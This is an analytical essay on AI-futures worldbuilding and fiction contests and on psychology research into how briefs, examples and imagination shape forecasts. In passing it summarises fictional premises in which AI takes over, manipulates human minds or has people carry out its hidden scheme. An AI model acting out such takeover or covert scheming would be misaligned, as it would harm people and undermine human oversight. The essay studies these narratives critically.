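The history and English departments at Iowa State University held their contest in spring 2024. *Worldbuilding Workshop* (Monroe and Fitzpatrick, 2024), the slides for an information session, gives the prompt as "Imagine a future that includes A.I." The world also had to make an interesting setting for a game. The organisers did not specify a year or a level of AI, or say whether things should go well. John Monroe, a historian, got the idea for the contest from a comparison he used in teaching, that science fiction is like historical analysis in reverse. Historians use evidence to work out the way many changes unfolded together, while science-fiction writers imagine the changes first.

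Students entered in teams of two to five. Before writing, the organisers advised, they should brainstorm a technology, read something scholarly about it and revise the idea. They could then split up to work out its effects on politics, culture and the economy, and meet again to check whether the parts fit together. Monroe had tried writing a world description from scratch and found it overwhelming. The contest's *Rules & Instructions* let students use chatbots for ideas but not for text, and warned that AI overuses clichés and that clichéd entries wouldn't win.

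The rubric adds up to 100 points.

| Part of the entry | Points | What judges looked for |
|---|---|---|
| World description | 40 | A future shaped by AI, all required topics, originality, coherence |
| Annotated bibliography | 30 | Correct citation, varied sources, good summaries, use of the sources in the world |
| Reflection | 10 | A clear account of the world, the team's process and its lessons |
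| Character roles and story hooks | 10 | Roles and plots that follow from the world and suit a game |
| Quality of writing | 10 | Clarity, grammar, style and tone |

The rubric gives no points for how likely a world is or how good it would be to live in. Coherence, only one of four things the judges considered in the world description, comes closest to a test of realism, so a team could earn full marks for a world it thought impossible. The bibliography had to include at least three sources and explain how the team had used them, so a reader could trace some of a world's ideas to where they came from. None of the other three projects rewarded documenting sources so heavily.

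Teams left their names off their entries, which should have made it harder for judges to favour people they knew. At the awards ceremony, when entries could no longer be changed, teams could volunteer for a live critique from Dallas Dickinson, a video-game executive who was one of the judges.

Iowa State University's *Students use humanities, social science research to imagine game worlds* reports the results. Quinn Young and Lev Schaul, who studied aerospace engineering and computer science, won $750 for *Eikre*. In their world, an AI spreads like a virus through people's brains and tries to "optimize" them, which strips away what makes each person human. Lilah Hegarty and Ian Hutchison won $250 for *Clerics of Europa*, in which the Soviet Union conquers the world in the 1950s and eventually creates an AI, a Marxist-Leninist "super-mind" that blurs the line between ideology and religion.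 *Bananas Republic*, about AI surveillance and inequality in a future Latin America, received an honourable mention.

All three worlds are grim, although nobody had asked for grim ones. They are inventions, not forecasts, and *Clerics of Europa* couldn't be a forecast because it starts from something that didn't happen.

The game may largely explain why all three recognised entries were grim. Teams had to supply three to five story hooks, and the organisers asked what problems, conflicts or adventures players would enjoy. It is hard to set such a game in a world where AI has cured disease and everyone gets on. Students had probably also met more sinister AIs than kindly ones in games and films, and judges looking for fresh ideas may have found the gloomy entries more interesting. The sample is also tiny, so the result could be chance. If grim and cheerful worlds were equally common and equally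 good, all three entries would be grim one time in eight.

### Hope, after a ninety-minute course

Existential Hope is part of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes safe and beneficial technology. In its *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* (2026), Existential Hope announced a $10,000 challenge with the line "Imagine a future where AI has gone right." Anyone aged 16 or over could enter, alone or in a team, and use AI tools. Entrants first had to complete a free 90-minute online course.

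When the institute launched the course, elte wrote in *elteerkers's Quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that it was meant to bring in people without technical backgrounds and would probably offer little new to people already worried about AI risk. An AI avatar leads students step by step through building a world for 2035. They learn how the parts of a society affect one another and how to weigh the tradeoffs of a world with AI. Guest lecturers cover subjects such as jobs, climate technology and brain implants. One lecture is about red-teaming the future, or attacking a plan to find its weak points. Aguirre, who helped run FLI's 2022 contest, gave another.

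Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding Course Worksheet* gives entrants practice in describing a major crisis that their world overcame, how it was solved, and why the future is desirable. Then it asks them to critique their own work: "What part might be too easy? What barrier could challenge it?" This is close to what Kokotajlo wanted from FLI in 2022, when he worried that entrants would make things too easy for themselves. The worksheet is gentler, since it lets writers decide what counts as too easy and doesn't ask for a probability. Someone who has just finished a course on hopeful futures may not be the best judge of that. Still, readers who see the answers learn where the writer felt least sure, which FLI's entrants could reveal only in interviews.

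A crisis in one of these worlds is therefore weak evidence that its writer expects one. In FLI's 2022 contest, the writers added the alarms themselves.

The Existential Hope team reviewed the entries for imagination, ambition grounded in reality, coherence and hopefulness. Grounded meant that someone could trace a path from today to the imagined world, and a hopeful world had to be "meaningfully good without feeling naive". The best world overall would win $5,000, and there were prizes of $1,000 each for visuals, transformative technology, inspiring vision, transformed sector and institution. An entrant who knew about hospitals but not treaties could therefore still win a prize, whereas FLI in 2022 had required every entrant to answer questions about both.

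Existential Hope was to name the winners in mid-July. Its public gallery is more useful than a list of winners for judging how the brief influenced the entries, because it was meant to include every submission. In June 2026 the gallery had ten pages of worlds built by course participants. In *Promptopia 2035*, AI exists mainly as a tool that performs tasks and has no goals of its own. In *The Open Horizon Network*, the world has moved away from profit-driven digital monopolies, and in *The Dawn of the Living Council*, open-source AI has replaced failed centralised corporate networks. One entry is labelled in its title as a test, not a real submission, but its opening, in which the communities with the least energy in 2035 learn the fastest, is similar to the other entries.

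Two worlds on one page begin with the fall of the technology companies. This may be chance, or it may come from the course. Every entrant had taken the course, so nobody can compare their worlds with those of people who hadn't.

Existential Hope had also held an earlier challenge, set in 2045. The winner, described on Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* podcast, was *Cities of Orare*, where AI-powered prediction markets make people collectively wiser. Prediction markets were also central to Wagner's *Peace Through Prophecy*. They are popular with people who write about AI on forums such as LessWrong, and they suit a hopeful brief because a writer can use them to improve every government at once. *Rising Choir*, about a world where AI and robots are part of everyday life, came second.

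### Later contests

Anousheh Ansari, chief executive of the prize foundation XPRIZE, also lectured on the Existential Hope course. In 2026 XPRIZE ran its own contest for optimistic science fiction, the Future Vision XPRIZE, which asked for film trailers. It received more than 2,500 entries (Kelley, 2026, *Future Vision XPRIZE*), far more than any of the other contests. The public chose an audience award by comparing the top fifty in pairs. Google's *Watch the winning trailer from the Future Vision XPRIZE, The Gifted* (2026) announced the main winner on 28 September. Its makers used AI to produce it, and their prize is a $2.5 million equity investment towards a feature film (Mega, 2026, *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE*). An investor has to care whether people will buy tickets, so the judges had good reason to prefer an exciting premise to a believable one.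 A trailer also has no room to explain why events happen, which critics at AI Impacts had asked writers to do.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's *Envisioning the Future of Computing Prize* (2026), an essay contest for students, produced something closer to the Iowa State worlds. It drew 60 submissions, and the $10,000 grand prize went to Rachel Sava, a doctoral student in health sciences, for "Superintelligence, Superintimate", an essay about AI that connects to the brain and what may happen if companies sell it for more than medical needs. Two groups of university judges, two years apart, thus gave first prize to a future in which AI gets into people's heads, though Sava was making an argument about a technology that people are developing, while the future in *Eikre* was a setting for a game.

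The Protopian Prize, which the digital-governance group Metagov ran from May to July 2026, asked for stories about futures that were neither flawless nor catastrophic, in which people meet obstacles and make real progress. Kevin Kelly, one of the judges, coined "protopian" to describe a future that improves a little at a time. One of the prizes was for stories about public AI. Metagov has since chosen winners and invited the public to an online reading. The brief is no more neutral than the others, because it excludes sudden change in either direction. A writer who expected a fast takeoff would have had to set that view aside.

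GPU World, a $100,000 contest that closed in October 2026 and was due to announce its winners in December, openly fixed the pace of AI progress. Its premise, set out in *What if the world had one GPU per person?*, is that the best AI stops improving on 1 September 2026 and only becomes faster and cheaper, until by 2040 everyone has a model of that quality to themselves. The organisers left the tone to entrants, who could decide whether this leads to tireless surveillance or patient tutors, so differences in tone between entries should reflect something about the writers. The premise still rules out superintelligence, and with it most of the dangers that FLI had asked about in 2024.

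### What the comparison can bear

| Project | What organisers asked for | Who wrote | Money | Futures that resulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 2023 | Ways AI could get out of control | One team with outside help | No prize | Two takeovers, with extinction implied |
| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | How superintelligence might threaten humanity | Film-makers, designers, students and others | $70,000 | Warnings, half of them set in the future |
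| Iowa State, 2024 | A game world that includes AI | Student teams | $1,000 | Three grim worlds among those recognised |
| Existential Hope, 2026 | A future where AI has gone right | Anyone who took the course | $10,000 | Hopeful worlds set in 2035 |

Organisers who asked for a particular tone always got it, but their briefs may have affected only who entered. A cheerful entry to Superintelligence Imagined would have failed the main criterion, so people who wanted to write one had no reason to enter and could wait for another contest.

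Some of the same people and organisations asked for both hope and danger, so different beliefs about AI do not seem to explain why the contests differed. FLI asked for bright futures in 2022 and for dangers in 2024. Erkers judged the contest about danger while directing the programme about hope, and Aguirre lectured for that programme. Nell Watson, another of the 2024 judges, had led a team at the same AI Safety Camp as von Wendt. These people apparently thought the public needed both kinds of story, so the tone of the entries is weak evidence of how likely the organisers considered either kind of future.

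Von Wendt's work offers a small example of what a writer keeps from one brief to the next. He won one of the $10,000 prizes in 2024 for *The Great Plan*, in which people carry out an AI's scheme without understanding it and some of them wonder what all the new data centres are for. Nobody knows what the data centres are for in *A Friendly Face* either. The contest may have changed the length, medium and audience, but he kept the central image. Both briefs asked for danger, however, so this can't show what he would have written if asked for hope.

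The brief may affect the role a technology plays more than which technologies appear. Open-source AI brings down the world's supply chains in *Agentic Mess* and replaces the failed corporate networks in *The Dawn of the Living Council*. It was a familiar subject that could serve as the cause of a disaster or as the remedy a good ending needed. A policymaker who read only one of these collections could form a firm opinion about open-source AI that depended heavily on the organisers' choice of ending.

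The Iowa State contest is the only one of the four that could have shown what people write when nobody asks for a tone, but the game interfered. Its students also differed from the other writers in age, training and what they stood to win. A first prize of $750 for a team that has to produce thousands of words and a bibliography will mostly attract people who enjoy the work, while a $10,000 prize can attract professionals, who are good at working out what judges want. The projects also took place at different stages of AI development. Agents mostly didn't work when the camp team wrote about them in 2023, and by 2026 Existential Hope's entrants could use one to help them write.

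Iowa State's organisers could have learned more with little extra work. They already had one group of students, one rubric and anonymous entries. If they had randomly given half the teams the same prompt without the game, and had published every entry instead of only the three they recognised, readers could have seen how much of the gloom came from the need for something to fight.

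## Studies of how tasks, examples and writers change what is imagined

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to different briefs for writing about advanced AI. But researchers have paid several groups to write about AI, and psychologists have tested the effects of examples, discussion and imagination, mostly in experiments on other subjects.

### Who writes

In the summer of 2023, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger asked residents of the European Union to write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news five years later (*Anticipating Impacts*, 2023). They recruited 52 news consumers, 52 content creators (journalists, copywriters and other professional writers) and 52 technology developers. They paid each participant £11, plus £2 for the 10% of stories they judged most creative, specific, believable and plausible. They kept 119 stories after removing those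 that were off topic or probably written by a chatbot.

| Group | Stories | Harms the group stressed | Thought labelling AI content would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 35 | Addiction, mental distress, not knowing what to trust | 15% |
| Content creators | 41 | Worse journalism | 29% |
| Technology developers | 43 | Hacking and other security failures | 18% |

Developers were also by far the most likely to propose technical remedies, such as automated fact-checkers. All three groups wrote about lost jobs, fake news and polarisation, but nobody mentioned the environmental cost of AI, which experts often list.

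The groups had slightly different briefs, which weakens the evidence that a writer's work shapes the future they imagine. People in a pre-test had struggled to write about unfamiliar characters, so the researchers told participants to choose a main character from their own group. A story about someone reading the news will tend to include a reader's troubles whoever writes it. Asking some journalists to write about readers, and some readers about journalists, would have separated the two effects. The numbers are also small. The gap over labelling is eleven content creators to five news consumers.

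The brief may have suggested some of the harms too. It listed inaccuracy, poor attribution of sources and bias as limitations of generative AI, and all three appeared in the stories. There was no comparison group that hadn't seen the list, so we can't tell how many writers would have thought of these harms anyway.

In their next study, *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked people in the United States to write about the effects of personal chatbots, good or bad, and kept 106 stories. About half contained something undesirable, and 44% something desirable. The writers were paid and had probably signed up for the money rather than the tone, unlike people who enter a contest for hopeful futures. Comparing these stories with the 2023 ones therefore suggests that a brief affects what people write as well as who chooses to write, although the two studies also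 differed in country and subject.

More stories described benefits than harms for individuals (47 against 40), but for society more described harms than benefits (26 against 5). Writers imagined a chatbot helping someone lose weight or cope with depression, but also rising unemployment and people no longer talking to each other. If this pattern holds for more powerful AI, an organiser who asks for a day in one person's life will get a more cheerful future than one who asks for a history of the world. FLI asked for both in 2022, but it had also ruled out a gloomy history.

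The researchers looked for differences between kinds of people as well. Of the white writers, 59% described something undesirable, compared with 44% of the others, and this was the only statistically significant difference. But they had tested nine characteristics against two outcomes, which makes 18 tests. If none of the characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be

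1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%.

The researchers themselves called the analysis underpowered and exploratory, and the result is best treated as a guess for a larger study to check.

Most published scenarios about technology come from experts. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers from the previous ten years that used scenarios to explore new technologies. In 21 papers, the largest group, people outside the research team only rated or commented on scenarios. Experts alone had written the scenarios in 19 of those 21.

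Language models wrote the scenarios in only two of the 59 papers, but they are becoming common authors. When Kieslich and colleagues contacted 16 people whose chatbot stories looked machine-written, 14 withdrew from the study. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing stories that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote for different countries. The stories were also very alike. The model was small and is now well out of date, but the result gives contests that allow AI tools a reason to check whether their entries are becoming alike.

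Researchers can also give a model many different writing briefs. For *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), they had a model write stories about the harms of AI in the news without resolving them, then rewrite each story as if a certain policy were in force. Telling the model not to resolve the harms was probably necessary, because many writers in the 2023 study had added remedies without being asked, often through a brave journalist who fights misinformation.

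### What a sample story does

Organisers often show writers what a finished entry looks like. AI Impacts had a collection of vignettes online before its June 2021 workshop, and AI Futures Project named three scenarios that would have earned its prize. In 1991 the design researchers David Jansson and Steven Smith tested how examples affect engineering students. They asked the students to design things like a bicycle rack for a car and a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them a picture of an existing design. Those students tended to repeat its main features, including the flaws, a tendency researchers call design fixation.

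In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (1993), Smith, Ward and Schumacher gave 94 students 20 minutes to draw new creatures for a planet like Earth. Fifty of them first spent 90 seconds looking at three sample creatures, all with four legs, antennae and a tail. On average, 37% of these students' creatures had a tail and 17% had antennae, compared with 15% and 5% for students who saw no samples. Students in both groups drew about three creatures each. In later experiments, a 23-minute break between the samples and the drawing did not significantly weaken the effect, and telling students to make their creatures very different from the samples did not reduce it.

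People can also copy a theme without copying any detail. In *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task* (Marsh, Bink and Hicks, 1999), participants saw sample creatures whose shared features all suggested hostility. The creatures they then invented had hostile features that appeared in none of the samples. A collection of vignettes in which AI usually turns on its makers might similarly lead people to write hostile AIs into different plots.

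The copying effect has held up, but it is less harmful than it first seemed. *Fixation or inspiration* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to them, and their ideas covered fewer categories but were more novel. Those who copied more also tended to have better ideas. A single unusual example helped most. The evidence on warnings is mixed. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) found that people stopped repeating flaws when explicitly told to avoid them, whereas Jansson and Smith's students had copied despite instructions. *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (Howard, Maier and colleagues, 2013) found that teaching student teams about fixation reduced it, but the study had only 12 teams.

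The results probably apply better to the elements of a vignette, such as a stolen model or a treaty, than to its plot. A student can add a tail to a creature without explaining it, but a vignette writer who borrows a treaty has to explain why anyone signed it, and critics may object to the explanation. Copying does little harm, and may even help, if the organiser wants one plausible story. It matters a good deal if the organiser wants to cover the range of possible futures or count how often a theme recurs. In that case, the organiser should show no samples, or samples that have little in common, because the 1993 students copied features that all three example creatures shared.

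Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, came closer to the subject. They asked 45 people to list the possible benefits and harms of a healthcare AI system. One group started straight away, another first read short AI-written stories about such systems, and a third discussed the stories with simulated experts. The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types and measured how evenly the answers were spread among them by their entropy, which was 2.33, 2.93 and 3.70 for the three groups. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an equivalent number of equally common types:

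2^2.33 ≈ 5, 2^2.93 ≈ 8 and 2^3.70 ≈ 13.

Stories therefore seem to widen what people think of, whereas Sio and colleagues found that examples narrowed it. The two findings may be compatible. Without stories, 79% of the answers already concerned harm to health, loss of service or loss of privacy, and a varied set of stories could have given people other worries to copy. One participant said the stories drew attention to the "masking of feelings", and the researchers' sample simulation has a stress monitor that flags possible "emotional masking". Some of the extra variety may therefore have come directly from the stories. The study of stories was also small, most participants had technical backgrounds, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately.

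### Writing alone or talking first

In Zhao and colleagues' study, the people who discussed the stories gave the most varied answers, yet psychologists have long known that talking in a group can make people produce fewer ideas. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987) found that four people working alone, whose ideas were then pooled with duplicates counted once, produced far more ideas than four people thinking aloud together. Fear of being judged and leaving the work to others explained only a little of the difference. In the decisive experiment, participants sat in separate rooms, and lights showed them when another member of their group was speaking. Those who had to wait until nobody else was speaking did about as badly as an ordinary group. Waiting apparently made people forget ideas or stop having them.

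Mullen, Johnson and Salas combined the available experiments in 1991 and confirmed this loss, which grew with group size. Gallupe and colleagues found in the same year that people who typed their ideas at the same time largely avoided it. Zhao and colleagues' participants each talked to simulated experts, so they did not have to compete with other people for a turn.

Most vignette workshops avoid the problem because people draft alone before anyone comments. Participants in Eli Lifland's workshop valued the writing more than the discussion. In a workshop reported in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), participants also began alone, spending about 15 minutes writing an optimistic story about AI reducing harm in their own fields. They then spent about 45 minutes reading the stories aloud and discussing them.

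The older experiments counted ideas, though, and a vignette needs a few ideas that fit together. A critic who asks what the US government would do adds only one idea, but it may change half the story. Diehl and Stroebe's result supports having people think of futures separately, especially if the organisers want a wide range, but it doesn't justify skipping the criticism. Teams that plan a whole world together from the first meeting, as FLI encouraged, could lose more ideas by taking turns to speak.

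### Does imagining a future make it seem likelier?

Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that people who had imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than people who had imagined a Ford victory did. The usual explanation is that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily it comes to mind, and imagining it makes that easier. Carroll's task is closer to vignette writing than Tversky and Kahneman's study of forecasters in Istanbul, because his participants supplied the picture themselves instead of reacting to a detail in the question.

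Imagining an event also made it seem more likely in many later experiments, but the effect can reverse. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. When the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, the students who imagined the disease thought they were more likely to get it than those who had not. When the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver, they thought it less likely.

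This matters because people who write vignettes often treat difficulty in writing a future as evidence against it. When the *AI 2027* team couldn't write a believable long pause in AI development, they may have learned something about governments. But Sherman's result suggests that the difficulty would have lowered their estimate of how likely a pause was even if they only lacked material, for instance because they knew far more about AI laboratories than about treaties. Gradual futures, in which people lose control through thousands of small decisions, are also harder to picture than a takeover, so writers and readers may underrate their likelihood.

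Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that people who explained how an event could turn out in more than one way were less swayed by any one explanation, provided that the alternative was plausible. *AI 2027* therefore probably misleads its readers less with two endings than it would with one, but the second ending helps less with readers like Max Harms, who thought it needed miracles.

These experiments used brief exercises and mostly unfamiliar events. Someone who has argued about AI for years is probably harder to persuade, and Michael Vassar still thought that his own prize-winning world would probably fall apart before 2045. New readers may be easier to persuade. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports that AI-written counterfactuals, personalised for each reader, make distant policy risks feel close. A risk can feel close without seeming probable, though either effect may satisfy campaigners.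 Organisers could easily measure the effect on writers by asking them to estimate the probability of a scenario's main events before and after writing.

### Does AI speculation only mirror its authors?

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that speculation about advanced AI mostly reflects the worldview of the people who produce it. He traces it to the science fiction that engineers admire, which he thinks can make an idea seem established whether or not it is sound. He also blames three beliefs common among people who study existential risk, which are transhumanism (using technology to overcome human limits), total utilitarianism (making the sum of wellbeing as large as possible) and strong longtermism (giving priority to the far future). He complains that such writers treat human interests as all compatible and overlook present inequalities. One of the books he criticizes is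 *Life 3.0* by Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) adds that such narratives present AI's path as predetermined and narrow policy debate to extreme scenarios.

Some evidence supports this. The question list for the workshop at The Curve left out jobs and elections, whereas Kieslich and colleagues' paid writers often wrote about lost jobs and political manipulation, and few imagined people losing control of AI. But those writers were writing about the news five years ahead, which leads more naturally to elections than to superintelligence, so the different briefs explain part of the contrast.

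The paid writers also had a shared outlook. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that all three groups wrote about disinformation and jobs because the public debate was full of them, and nobody thought of the environment. Replacing one group of writers with another changes what gets left out. That is a good argument for having several kinds of writer, but it doesn't show that specialists are more biased than everyone else.

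Differences within the field seem fairly small. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), researchers from several disciplines rated how risky and how imminent four AI risk scenarios were. Only one of the eight comparisons between disciplines was statistically significant, and only barely, although governance researchers tended to see the scenarios as more imminent. The similar ratings could reflect persuasive evidence or a shared worldview. The field draws on a narrow population. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, of whom 68% were men. Of the 211 whose region it lists, 79% were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa. However, *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that prominent AI experts range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic, so they can hardly all be projecting the same outlook.

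The criticism that these stories treat the future as predetermined fits some better than others. It fits *AI 2027* poorly, because which of its two endings happens depends on one committee's decision. Grba's complaint that the stories assume people's interests are compatible is stronger, at least against hopeful worlds. Mako Yass, for example, didn't believe his own scene in which a convention agrees on how to combine everyone's wishes.

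A belief's origin does not show that it is false, and a dated story can be checked whatever its author's philosophy. If Kokotajlo's circle had only been projecting its hopes and fears, his 2021 vignette should have done badly throughout. But its technical forecasts mostly did well, and its largest miss was about propaganda, which many of his early readers also feared. The worldview criticism is therefore most useful when critics identify the steps of a story that the writer's circle is likely to get wrong, so that other people can check them.
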